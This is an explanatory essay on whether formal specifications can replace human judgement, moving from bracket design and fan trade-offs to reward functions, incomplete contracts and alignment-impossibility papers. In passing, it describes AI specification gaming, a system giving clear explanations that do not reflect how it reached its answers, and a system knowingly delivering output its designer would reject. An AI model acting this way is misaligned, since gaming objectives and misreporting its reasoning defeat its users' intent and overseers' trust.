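# The limits of formal specification in design and optimisation

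## Formal specifications and the judgement they would replace

A formal specification states what someone wants precisely enough for a machine to check or score any candidate result against it. Structural engineers write specifications when they use software to shape a part, programmers write them to prove a program correct, and AI developers write them when they choose the quantity that training will increase. Formal specifications are attractive mostly because a computer can compare millions of candidates with a written rule, whereas an engineer has time to look at only a handful.

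Without a specification, a person has to judge each result. Human judgement here means the ability to accept, reject or rank a particular result without a stated rule that settles it. An experienced engineer may reject a drawing at a glance and then need several minutes to explain why. Her intent is what she would accept or reject if she understood the result, whether or not she has written any of it down. When she writes a specification, she tries to put that intent into a form that can be applied in her absence.

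### The general form

The simplest specifications give only a yes or a no. Computer Things' *What is a "Specification"?* (2021), a newsletter article on formal methods in software, defines a specification as a collection of statements that people use to decide whether a system is correct. In its example, a programmer tests a function, Max, that should return the largest number in a list, by requiring that Max of [1, 3, 2] equal 3. The test is precise, but a program that wrongly returns the greatest distance from zero also passes it, even though it gives 5 for the list [−5, 3]. More tests would rule out more wrong programs, but not all of them. It is better to state generally that the maximum is a member of the set and that no member is larger, although, according to a footnote, even this leaves open what Max should do with an empty set.

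Design problems usually need a ranking as well, because many candidates pass. The standard form is:

minimise f(x)
subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, for i = 1, …, m

Here x is a list of numbers that describes one candidate, such as its thicknesses and angles, or whether each small cell of space contains metal. The objective f gives each candidate a score, which should be as small as possible. Maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative. Each gᵢ expresses a constraint, a condition that every acceptable candidate must meet whatever its score. By convention the right-hand side is zero, so "stress of at most 200" becomes "stress minus 200 is at most 0". The candidates that meet all the constraints form the feasible set. An optimiser is any process, from a numerical solver to a trained AI system, that searches for candidates that score well on the objective.

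Constraints rule designs out, and objectives rank those that remain. A part that exceeds its stress limit by one per cent is rejected however light it is, whereas a gram more or less only changes an acceptable part's rank. Where several aims compete, somebody must also decide how much of one is worth how much of another before they can be combined into a single f.

Most quantities in a real problem are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what someone wants. For example, an engineer who wants a part that does not break aims for low simulated stress because that is the closest proxy she can compute.

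### A bracket of least mass

Suppose an engineer needs the lightest possible metal bracket to hold an instrument. She lets x describe the bracket's shape and f(x) its mass, and requires both g₁(x) = peak stress − 200 megapascals and g₂(x) = greatest deflection − 0.5 millimetres to be no greater than zero. The shapes the solver compares include two with these hypothetical figures: one weighs 210 grams, with a peak stress of 170 megapascals and a deflection of 0.45 millimetres, and the other weighs 180 grams, with a peak stress of 190 megapascals and a deflection of 0.48 millimetres. Both are feasible, so the solver returns the lighter one. Its holes are in the right places and the bolts would hold once installed, but a diagonal rib runs across the bolt heads, so no tool can reach them.

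The solver correctly solved the problem the engineer wrote, which was about mass, stress and bending. She wanted a bracket that somebody could mount and later remove. She knew this and would have said so if asked, but she probably left it out because she had always drawn brackets with reachable bolts without thinking about it. She may also have objections that occur to her only when she sees the part, for example that one strut looks too thin to survive handling or that there is nowhere to clip a cable. In the terms used from here on, her specification was too weak because it accepted a result that nobody wanted. If she had banned all material within ten centimetres of a bolt, it would have been too strong because it would have rejected parts that she would happily have used.

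Engineers who use generative design, in which software produces shapes from encoded requirements, know this problem well. Ryan McClelland designs spacecraft parts this way at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The designer marks regions that must contain metal and "obstacles", regions that must not. McClelland warns in *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* that the designer must define a keep-out zone for the bolt and washer at every hole, and that a hole without an obstacle filling it will probably end up closed. He says the obstacle should be 0.14 inches wider than the washer, to allow for the cutter and for positional error, so a quarter-inch bolt with a 0.468-inch washer needs a cylinder 0.608 inches wide. The obstacle should be at least twice as deep as the bolt is long, and the designer should also allow for the angle at which a tool will approach. According to Autodesk's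 *Connector Obstacle tool (Edit Model)*, the software feature that makes these obstacles keeps only the hole itself clear by default, so the designer has to select clearance for the bolt head and for the tool.

The engineer can repair her bracket by adding the constraint g₃(x) ≤ 0, where g₃(x) is the volume of metal in the tool's path. Adding a constraint cannot enlarge the feasible set, so the least achievable mass stays the same or rises. *Topology Optimization for Manufacturing with Accessible Support Structures* (2021) gives some idea, from a related case, of how much such a constraint can worsen a design. It adds the condition that a tool can reach the temporary supports that hold up a part during 3D printing. On a test bracket, the condition raised compliance (how far the part gives under load) by 10% in each of two build directions. It also reduced the volume of support material by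 about a quarter in one direction and 7.5% in the other.

A repair of this kind deals with the omission that somebody noticed. *Topology Optimization with Accessibility Constraint for Multi-Axis Machining* (2020) adds a constraint guaranteeing that a cutter can reach every point outside the part without a collision, but notes that machining also depends on tolerances and surface quality. Autodesk's tutorial *Activity 4* asks the designer to think about how people will use, install and maintain the part, which is good advice, but nobody could list every such consideration. Some needs arise only after the specification is written. McClelland recommends adding spare mounting holes because an unplanned need for them sometimes turns up during assembly and testing, and he suggests using plastic prototypes or virtual reality to check that the components can be installed.

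Formal specification can still be worthwhile despite these limits. McClelland (2022), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, compared expert design with software working from a specification on a real bracket for a balloon-borne telescope called EXCITE. The bracket had to fit two bolt patterns, stay clear of the light path, survive the shock of a parachute opening, have a lowest natural frequency above 100 hertz and weigh about 0.2 kilograms. Two expert engineers spent two days on it. One engineer using the software spent about 30 minutes encoding the requirements, and the software ran for about an hour. Its two designs reached 740 and 885 hertz of natural frequency per kilogram, against 240 for the experts' third attempt. The experts' fourth attempt met the requirements but could not readily be made by milling or 3D printing, which shows that people too can satisfy a written list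 and miss its purpose. The exact ratios deserve some caution because this is one bracket and the comparison comes from the method's developer, but the parts the software designed were made and held up in testing.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a result meets the specification, from validation, which checks that the specification matches the intent. People often validate by trying the result out. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification proves that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation shows that it does its intended job in its intended environment. In 1984, Barry Boehm phrased verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", wording that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats.

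The bracket with the unreachable bolts passes verification and fails validation. This kind of failure is common enough that NASA devotes a sidebar to it, which lists rework, delay, compromise with the customer and sometimes cancellation among the consequences. The suggested remedies mostly involve talking to people, and include writing an early account of how people will operate the system and going back to its users often.

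Verification is the more mechanical of the two, but it is only as reliable as the model it uses. When McClelland tested the EXCITE brackets, the measured natural frequencies were within 3% of prediction, but the loads at failure were generally more than 200% higher than predicted. He attributes the higher failure loads to a conservative way of reading peak stress. The error was on the safe side, but it meant the solver had used a stress figure far from the metal part's actual strength.

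Judgement enters this process when somebody writes the specification, deciding which loads to consider, where to set the limits and what to leave out, and again when somebody accepts the result. In a presentation to a systems engineering symposium, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) apply both verification and validation at each point. Verifying the requirements means checking that they are complete and correct, and validating them means checking that they represent what the customer needs. Verifying the product means checking for evidence that it satisfies the requirements, and validating it means checking that it satisfies the customer when representative operators use it in a representative setting. A machine can do much of the work of checking a product against its requirements, but checking either against the customer's needs requires information from outside the specification.

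In practice, writing the specification and judging the result are connected. The mass target strongly influences the shape that the software produces, and McClelland notes that the designer may have to adjust the target repeatedly until the design "looks good" to engineering judgement. "The algorithms do need a human eye," he says in NASA's *Generative Design*, because they sometimes make structures too thin. Formal specification therefore moves part of the judgement to an earlier stage rather than removing it. The claim that a specification can replace judgement is much stronger, because it implies that nobody needs to check the result once the specification is written.

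### Rewards and instructions

Machine learning uses the same general form as the bracket problem. In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions in a real or simulated environment and receives numbers in return, produced by a rule called the reward function. Training adjusts the system's parameters, θ, to increase the total of these numbers. It searches for the θ with the largest expected value of Σ r(sₜ, aₜ), where r is the reward for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ. Here θ takes the place of the bracket's shape, and the total reward, with its sign reversed, takes the place of its mass.

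Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug moved within a certain time, without breaking it or anything else. Rudner and Toner call this the ideal specification. The design specification is what she writes for the robot, which might be a formula that encourages it to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is the robot's observed behaviour, which may be the first sign that the formula was wrong.

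A reward function is a complete specification in the sense that it scores every possible behaviour, including behaviour nobody imagined, such as a robot throwing a mug across the room. It can still be badly incomplete as a replacement for the designer's judgement, because its scores can differ from those the designer would give. This difference leaves room for specification gaming, which means scoring well on the written objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

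A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. That objective is also a formal specification, because training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the word that followed. Rudner and Toner describe it as a "powerful, though far from perfect, proxy" for giving sensible responses. Developers usually train the model further, partly with rewards, so that it follows requests in ordinary language.

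A request such as "Design a light bracket for this instrument" is only a partial specification. It rules out many designs but leaves open how much bending is too much, how much stiffness to give up to save a gram, and any requirements about tools, so whoever reads it has to judge the remaining candidates. This works well with a competent colleague, who leaves room for the wrench without being told. A language model can also grade brackets against the request, which again gives every candidate a score. But most of what determines that score lies in the model's parameters, which nobody wrote as a statement of what the engineer wants.

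### Three questions about replacing judgement

Whether a specification can replace the engineer's judgement is really three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

One question is whether a complete specification can exist, meaning an objective and a set of constraints such that the engineer would accept whatever a good optimiser found. In a thin sense, it can. Dividing the space for the bracket into 1,000 cells, each either full or empty, gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible brackets, or about 10³⁰¹. If the engineer has a settled verdict on each of them, the list of her verdicts is a complete specification. But her verdicts may not be settled in advance. *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* (Boehm, 2000) discusses customers whose requirement is "I'll know it when I see it" (IKIWISI). If a verdict forms only while the customer is looking, there is no verdict to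 specify beforehand.

Another question is whether anyone can write the specification with reasonable effort. The list of verdicts fails this test, since compiling it would take more judgement than it could save. A useful specification has to be far shorter than the list and still agree with it on the designs an optimiser is likely to reach. Encoding the requirements for the EXCITE bracket took 30 minutes, which suggests that this sometimes takes little effort. But that figure excludes the work of arriving at the requirements and the experience behind NASA's standards for bolts and safety margins.

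The last question is whether a system that understands intent could do without a complete specification. Understanding intent here means being able to predict what the designer would accept in cases the specification does not settle, whatever is going on inside the system. A system that could do this well enough would keep the bolts clear without g₃, and it might do so even if nobody could write the full list of constraints. But somebody would still need grounds for trusting its predictions, and verification helps little where there is no written requirement to check against. A system could also correctly predict that the engineer would reject a part and deliver it anyway, if its training had rewarded something else.

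## Judging whether a problem can be fully specified

Before handing a problem to an optimiser, an engineer would like to know whether she has any chance of writing down everything that matters. People who write specifications for a living have a fair idea of which problems allow it. Galois, a company that uses mathematical proof to check software, often has to decide whether a client's system is a suitable case. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay that began as part of a talk in late 2024, argues that outside a few domains nobody could write a precise and coherent formal specification, however hard they tried. As a rule of thumb, it gives five marks of a useful one:

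- It is mathematically clean, which means that a fairly simple set of mathematical notions is enough to write it.
- It is easy to reason about, so that people can study the specification in order to understand the system.
- It is encapsulated. The system has a clear boundary between inside and outside, and the specification describes what happens there.
- Designers and users broadly agree that the system should match it.
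- It is stable under change, so that a new version of the system needs only small changes to the specification.

### Compilers, browsers and PDF

A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, has all five marks. Its input is code and its output is instructions, which must behave roughly as the code does. Hardly anyone disputes this requirement, and a faster method of translation doesn't change it. Programmers have already built a compiler, CompCert, with a proof that it works. Nobody has done the same for GCC, a compiler in everyday use, but Galois attributes this to expense alone. According to the essay, verifying GCC would probably cost less than one phase of Marvel's films, which cost about $2.2–2.4 billion.

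Nobody would know what to prove to verify a web browser. The nearest thing to a top-level specification might be the browser's user stories, which are short accounts of what somebody wants to do with it, and these are very hard to express formally. A browser seems to lack several marks of a fully specifiable problem, since it has to cope with whatever people put on the web, its users want different things from it, and its features keep changing.

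PDF files are hard to classify as good or bad, even though the format has a well-maintained standard, a huge supply of examples and many programs that read it. In a large collection, Galois could label some files good because they conformed tightly to the standard, and others bad because somebody had malformed them to attack the programs that read them, but it could not label the majority. This is because people blame the reading program when a file fails to open, so every program tries to repair faulty files. Each does this slightly differently, so two programs can produce different results from the same file.

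The company Galois spent several years formalising PDF for SafeDocs, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. It worked closely with the PDF Association, which develops the standard, and built a new language, DaeDaLus, for the purpose. The mathematics was manageable, but there was no agreement about what a PDF is. The resulting specification described neither what real PDF software does nor what Galois thinks it should do, and the company does not know how to turn it into one that people would accept. A strict specification would reject files that people open every day, while one that admitted whatever some program can open would let in some of the attacks.

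In Galois' experience, most systems have too many specifications, all of them partial. When the company asks a client for a specification, it may receive two slides or a 7,000-page requirements document. If the software contradicts the document, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that the team changed that behaviour six months ago. Writing a new specification together works little better, because the client has never thought about many of the situations it would have to cover. Boehm describes a similar customer, who will know what he wants when he sees it. Galois adds that engineers rarely need a complete specification to build something that works, and that informal documents are useful partly because they can be vague where nobody cares about the details.

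The five marks deserve some caution because they come from one company's experience and describe the projects that succeeded. According to a footnote, compilers are easy to specify only with tools that took half a century to develop, so what counts as easy to specify could change. But it is useful to distinguish systems that are hard to verify from systems that are impossible to specify. If AI makes proofs much easier, as Galois thinks it may, programmers could verify every compiler and would still have no statement of what a browser should do. A light metal bracket falls somewhere between the two. Its mass, stress and deflection have most of the marks, but "somebody can install and service it" has a much vaguer boundary, which includes hands, tools and anything the assembly team later attaches.

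### Specifying the parts

The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha works on formally specifying the layout of web pages, which is partly a matter of taste. He argues that most programs have many specifications, at different levels, and that the lower ones can often be formal even when the highest cannot. For example, his colleagues at the University of Washington set out to verify the software that controls a neutron therapy machine. Nobody knows enough to prove that the machine cures cancer, but it is possible to prove that the beam turns on and off when it should.

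No known formula captures whether a web page is "attractive and easy to use". A designer who wants such a page might choose two columns with toolbars and a footer, then put the footer's links in three columns on the left and the address on the right. A machine can check whether the page follows each of these decisions.

A machine cannot check the step from one level to the next. For example, a page can have every required column and still be ugly. Panchekha finds it tricky to tell whether a lower-level specification has usefully divided the problem above it or only hidden the problem elsewhere. An engineer who cannot specify everything she wants can still specify part of it. The keep-out cylinder around a bolt settles one part of "somebody can install this" and leaves the rest to her. She can also write much less if the person following the plan can improvise, because a plan for a machine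 has to anticipate everything that might happen.

### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Many problems have no settled requirements at the start. In 1973 Herbert Simon described ill-structured problems, which lack a definite test for recognising a solution. One of his examples is an architect designing a house for a client who starts with a few wishes and a budget, and thinks of further requirements only as the drawings take shape. Simon thought that the architect copes by working on one small, well-structured piece at a time, and that the border between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague. His account is an argument against finishing a specification before the work begins, but the architect and client may still be able to write a good one by the end.

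Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, also writing in 1973, were more pessimistic about what they called wicked problems, such as reducing poverty or crime. A planner who defines poverty as a lack of jobs has already partly chosen the remedy, so nobody can state the problem neutrally. Such problems are never clearly solved, people judge the results by different values, and planners cannot test a solution without affecting people's lives.

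A wicked problem lacks agreement and stability, so a formal specification of it will probably be bad. Human judgement doesn't settle it either. If residents disagree about what a good housing policy would achieve, they have no single verdict for a specification to reproduce. A planner who decides by instinct and one who writes a formula both choose between the residents' views, but residents can at least see the choice in the formula. Most engineering problems are ill-structured without being wicked. An engineer designing a bracket can decide on her own what it should do, and she can scrap a bad part and print another.

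*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) distinguishes three difficulties in specifying what an AI system should do: deciding what the target ought to be, finding out what people want and what an action will lead to, and keeping up when the target changes. To illustrate the difficulty of predicting consequences, Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a similar interaction, and the same capability becomes dangerous. Nobody could have written a specification that excluded this, because the danger depended on a fact that did not yet exist.

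Großmann also warns against relying on hindsight. If people decide what somebody intended only after seeing the harm, they can call almost any bad outcome unintended, and nobody can refute them. The remedy is to fix the intent in advance, much as courts in negligence cases judge an action by what the person could have known at the time. This rule is stricter than asking the engineer whether she likes the finished part, and some specifications fare better under it. The bracket with unreachable bolts still fails, because she always wanted to reach them, but a bracket without the spare mounting holes that somebody needed months later would pass.

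### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have worked for decades on a similar problem, in which one person (the principal) wants another (the agent) to act on her behalf. A complete contingent contract would perfectly align the agent's incentives with the principal's aims by fixing the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts are incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons why and look for a counterpart to each in the design of reward functions.

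| Cause of incompleteness | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | The parties fail to think of every circumstance | The designer overlooks a side effect |
| Cost of thinking and drafting | The parties decide that a case is not worth the effort of covering | The designer decides not to look for further cases or code for them |
| Cost of enforcement | The parties omit terms that need expensive evidence or invite disputes | Engineering limits restrict which rewards the designer can use |
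| Non-contractibility | Nobody can observe the circumstance, prove it or describe it unambiguously | No known technique can solve the learning problem |
| Planned renegotiation | The parties expect to know more later | The designer expects to revise the reward |
| Planned completion by a third party | A court or other adjudicator with better information will fill the gap | Somebody other than the designer will fill the gap |

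Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add three strategic causes of incomplete contracts. A party may keep quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal valuable information. Both parties may leave cases uncovered to discourage each other from wasteful investigation. They may also omit terms they could have included, to control opportunism over things that no contract can cover. These causes apply less neatly to machines, since designers do not bargain with them, although a designer may deliberately hide information from a system so that it learns better.

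Most causes of incomplete contracts concern effort or timing. With planned renegotiation and completion by a third party, economists assume that the parties could write a complete contract but would do worse by writing it too early. Non-contractibility is the only cause that comes close to making a term impossible to write, and even then the obstacle may be that a court could not verify it. The theory is therefore good reason to expect any particular reward function to be incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". But this does not show that every specification is incomplete in a way that matters.

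The harm an omission does depends on who or what interprets the document. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the contract looks complete without these exceptions. People can trade peas without listing every possible disaster because law and custom can supply the missing terms, but an optimiser that works only from the written objective cannot draw on either.

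*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to language models. One of its examples is the term "no harmful bias". Most people would agree to this term, but it settles few cases because what counts as harmful and what counts as bias depend on context. Agreement on a phrase is therefore weak evidence of the kind of agreement Galois looks for.

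### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, makes the case against short specifications with an imaginary device that cannot fill any gaps at all. The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine, which resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Its user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. If a coin would reset time with 99% probability on heads and 1% on tails, the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general the device multiplies an outcome's ordinary probability, p(o), by its chance of escaping a reset:

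new probability of o ∝ p(o) × (1 − r(o))

where r(o) is the reset probability that the user has chosen. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to".

In the story, a man in a wheelchair wants to save his mother from a burning building. The device does not understand English, so he selects her body with a photograph and a scanner and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each prohibition excludes only one way of getting her out, so to exclude every way he might dislike, he would have to record his verdict on every possible future. He also cares about her health and state of mind and, to a lesser degree, the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

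The formula shows how much the result depends on the objective the man chose. Suppose, to invent some figures, that his mother would ordinarily have a one in a hundred chance of being rescued by a firefighter and a one in a million chance of being thrown clear by an explosion. If the objective scores both outcomes equally, the rescue remains 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes the more likely outcome only if its weight is more than 10,000 times that of the rescue, which will happen if each extra metre adds enough to the score. Giving no extra reward for distance beyond the far pavement would therefore make the device much safer, but still not safe, because a trapped woman may be more likely to fall from a window than to meet a firefighter, and the fall would also satisfy the objective.

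Yudkowsky's argument depends on three premises: people value many things that do not reduce to one, they cannot foresee which of these a given plan will affect, and the device searches plans they would never consider. All three are plausible for a powerful optimiser acting on the whole world. He grants that a finite description of a person's judgements exists, though not a small one, and he excludes genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". That exception covers a solver that decides only where the metal in a bracket goes, since few of the engineer's values are at stake and she looks at the part before anyone bolts it to an instrument. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky added that his point concerned how much a system would have to be made to value, not what it could predict or understand. This distinction is central to a later dispute about language models.

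### Claims to have proved impossibility

Some recent papers go further and claim a proof. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, takes harm as the thing to specify and uses information theory. Let O be the true verdict on a case, harmful or not, and let S be the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the verdict is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is

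I(O; S) < H(O)

so that some uncertainty always remains. The proof sketch has two steps. Harm is external to the specification, and so contains information that the specification lacks. But perfect capture would require the two quantities to be equal, in which case the specification would fully determine what is harmful. These cannot both be true, so capture is never perfect.

The theorem depends on what "external" means. If it only means that the standard comes from outside the system, the theorem is false. For example, if a post office decides to charge more for parcels over two kilograms, a sorting machine with that rule and accurate weights captures the standard completely. If "external" means that no specification can determine the verdict, the proof assumes its conclusion. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) restates the theorem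 for concepts that are ambiguous or depend on context, and derives it partly from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about its source. But that result allows the amount of information to be the same before and after processing, so the theorem's strict inequality still depends on externality. The paper also weakens the claim in places, stating only that complete specification "may be impossible".

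Ambiguity is the better premise for arguing that a problem can't be fully specified. When a doctor can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, people disagree about which choice does less harm, and no fixed rule can match all of them. Young proposes scoring a system by the share of the entropy in people's labels that its predictions capture. If the labels for 1,000 such cases had an entropy of 0.8 bits and the predictions captured 0.4 bits, the system would score one half. Another doctor might score no better, because some of the missing information is disagreement between people, which would remain if a person replaced the specification.

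The inequality also doesn't separate bad specifications from good ones. Suppose that harmful and harmless cases are equally common, and that a specification gets 1% of each wrong. It captures about 0.92 of the 1 bit available. It is incomplete by Young's definition, but many people would happily use it. Whether they should depends on which cases it gets wrong and whether an optimiser will seek them out, and entropy measures neither. Young accepts that dividing cases into harmful and harmless leaves out degrees of harm, and recommends building systems that operate safely despite the gaps. The later paper suggests hardware limits on a machine's speed, force and reach. These limits are also formal specifications, at the lower level that Panchekha describes, and an engineer can check them without defining harm.

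Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a philosophical argument, which has three premises in the April 2026 version. First, facts about what people choose cannot settle what they ought to choose, as David Hume argued. Second, values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin argued, so no single function can rank every outcome. Third, a capable system changes the world until the terms of a fixed specification no longer fit. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, defined as explaining itself clearly. The system might then learn to give clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers, which the original specification could not distinguish from accurate ones.

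Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine one another. A developer who gathers more data about people's choices gets a fuller record of their conflicts. If she keeps several objectives instead of one, the system still has to choose between them when it acts. Both remedies become outdated as the system changes the world around it.

The premise about facts and values is weak in the engineer's case, because she wants a part she would accept and isn't asking what she ought to want. The premise about plural values describes a difficulty that people face too. Spizzirri's alternative is to resolve conflicts case by case and leave the resolutions open to revision, which is "all that humans manage". The premise about a changing world seems the strongest, but how strong it is depends on the system. A text generator with millions of users may well change what people mean by honesty, whereas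 a bracket doesn't change what "within reach" means.

Like Young, Spizzirri allows that a limited problem can be adequately specified. Spizzirri criticises closed specifications, which stop changing in response to whatever they govern. These are often adequate for bounded, single-task tools that are monitored from outside, but become dangerous for autonomous systems that outgrow them. Spizzirri argues that periodic retraining only replaces one closed specification with a newer one, but grants that this can keep it tolerably up to date. The argument is not a proof, because it covers only known remedies and leaves open whether an unknown one might succeed.

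Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that safe policies take up zero volume in the space of all possible policies. A safe policy could still be easy to specify, just as the number 2 takes up zero length on the number line but is easy to write down. Yao also claims that checking whether a system is safe is coNP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case. Großmann points out that such worst-case results do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify, and accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives can be met under restricted conditions.

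*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) bears more directly on specifications that only try to be good enough. Nayebi considers N agents, some of them human, who must reach approximate agreement on M objectives with high probability. Once N or M is large enough, the agents cannot avoid a certain communication overhead, however much computing power they have. They can still reach agreement, but settling for approximate agreement does not remove the overhead.

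### Where formulas match or beat experts

Psychological research gives reason to doubt that experts possess something valuable that no rule could express, an impression that arguments about incompleteness can leave. Paul Meehl, who began this work in the 1950s, compared expert judgement with fixed formulas applied to recorded facts as ways of predicting what would happen to people, such as whether a prisoner on parole would offend again. The formulas usually did at least as well. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that the formulas did not even need careful tuning, since adding up sensible predictors with equal weights could also beat the experts. When William Grove and colleagues pooled the available comparisons in 2000, formulas matched or beat expert judgement in most of them.

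A university might score applicants with a formula that puts their school grades and test scores on a common scale and adds them up. The total is a very crude specification of a promising student, but the same facts always produce the same score. An admissions officer, by contrast, may weigh grades heavily in the morning and be swayed by a vivid essay in the afternoon.

The result depends above all on having an outcome that everyone accepts and somebody can measure. Records show, at least roughly, whether a person on parole offended again, so researchers could judge who had predicted better without relying on either side's opinion. People still had to choose the predictors, and a formula uses only what somebody has recorded. In Meehl's example, a man's habits make it very likely that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, so any human observer would overrule the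 formula. The formulas also rated people who already existed. If a university could create applicants to maximise the sum of grades and test scores, it would be relying on that sum in a much harder setting.

In these studies, the experts were making forecasts, which could turn out to be wrong. McClelland's comparison of brackets for the EXCITE telescope could also be checked, because natural frequency per kilogram is measurable and both sides accepted it as a goal. The engineer is forecasting too when she judges whether a strut is too thin to survive handling, and a formula with enough data on broken struts might well do better. But she sets the standard herself when she decides how much stiffness to give up to save a gram. Dawes could use crude weights because later events showed whether they worked, whereas the engineer may have nothing to check her weighting of grams against stiffness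 except her own opinion of the resulting part.

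## Turning competing aims into one objective

An engineer choosing between a lighter bracket and a stiffer one may have only her own opinion to guide her, but an optimiser needs a rule to rank them. A single objective has to rank one above the other or score them equally. There are several standard ways to combine two scores into one, and the choice between them can determine which design ranks first.

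### Three fans

Suppose she has to choose a cooling fan for her instrument. She scores three fans on cost and noise, where lower is better. Fan A scores 1 for cost and 9 for noise, fan B scores 5.5 for both, and fan C scores 9 for cost and 1 for noise. All three are Pareto-optimal, because switching from one to another always improves one score and worsens the other.

The most common way to combine the scores is a weighted sum. If cost has weight w, between 0 and 1, and noise has the remaining weight, 1 − w, the totals are:

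A: w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 8w
B: 5.5w + 5.5(1 − w) = 5.5
C: 9w + (1 − w) = 1 + 8w

The totals for A and C always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or less. No linear weighting gives B the lowest total, although many people would buy it as a sensible compromise. If the engineer instead chooses the fan whose worse score is lowest, the result is B, with 5.5 against 9 for A and C.

| Rule | Fan chosen |
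|---|---|
| Smallest weighted sum, with more weight on cost | A |
| Smallest weighted sum, with more weight on noise | C |
| Lowest cost with noise of at most 6 | B |
| Lowest cost with noise of at most 5 | C |
| Lowest cost, with noise only breaking ties | A |
| Lowest noise, with cost only breaking ties | C |
| Smallest worst score | B |
| Smallest sum of squared scores | B |

The fans and their scores are the same in every row, so choosing a formula is already a judgement. The right formula depends on what the fans are for. If a factory needs 100 fans and only the averages matter, 50 of A and 50 of C average 5 on both aims, which is better than 100 of B. A weighted sum then correctly rules out B. An engineer who needs one fan can't buy half of A and half of C, so this reason for rejecting B doesn't apply.

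### What speaks for each rule

A weighted sum sets a constant exchange rate between objectives. With w = 0.75, one point of cost counts as much as three points of noise. A weighted sum is easy to explain and usually easy to optimise, and if every weight is positive, the best-scoring design is Pareto-optimal. Its main weakness is that the rate is constant. Going from 8 to 9 for noise may make a room unusable while going from 1 to 2 is barely audible, but a weighted sum penalises both equally.

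Hard limits suit aims with a natural threshold, such as a legal maximum or the stress at which a part breaks. They are simple to check, but a small change in a limit can raise the cost considerably. Tightening the noise limit from 6 to 5 replaces B with C and raises the cost score by 3.5. An engineer who picks a round number for a limit may make a large trade-off without noticing.

A strict priority order suits someone who would never accept any loss on one aim for any gain on a lower one. Few people mean this literally, even when they say that safety comes first. The lower aims only break ties, and finely measured quantities hardly ever tie, so the lower aims have almost no effect. Suppose fans are scored on noise and cost, with lower scores better and noise given priority. A fan that scores 1 for noise and 9 for cost then beats one that scores 1.01 for noise and 1 for cost. Someone who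 says "safety first" probably wants a strict safety limit, and then ordinary trade-offs among the designs that meet it.

Minimising the worst score makes sense when a design is only as good as its weakest aspect, but it requires the scores to be comparable. If the engineer measured noise in points half the size, the noise scores would double and the worst scores would become 18 for A, 11 for B and 9 for C, so C would win. Somebody therefore has to decide that 5.5 for noise is as bad as 5.5 for cost. Improving the better score also makes no difference under this rule, so a fan with 5.5 for cost and 1 for noise would only tie with B.

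Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out a more careful method, multi-attribute utility, in a 1976 book. An analyst first measures how much the engineer values different levels of each aim, on a scale from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. For example, the analyst asks which noise level she would accept for certain in place of a coin toss between the best and the worst. That level gets a utility of 0.5. In the simplest form of the method, the total utility of a fan with cost x₁ and noise x₂ is

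u(x₁, x₂) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂), with k₁ + k₂ = 1

To find k₁, the analyst asks the decision-maker whether she prefers a fan with the best cost and the worst noise or a gamble that gives the best of both with probability p and the worst of both otherwise. The value of p at which she has no preference is k₁.

The sum is valid only if she doesn't care how good and bad levels are paired. She must be indifferent between a coin toss that gives her either the best of both aims or the worst of both, and one that gives her the best of one and the worst of the other, with the coin deciding which. If she isn't, she can often use a more general form, which adds the term (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁(x₁)u₂(x₂) and doesn't require k₁ and k₂ to add up to 1. If k₁ and k₂ are both zero, only the product remains, so a design that scores zero on either aim has zero utility. B can have the highest multi-attribute utility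 because u₁ and u₂ can be curved, as in the row with squared scores. The method requires a long interview with questions that few people have considered.

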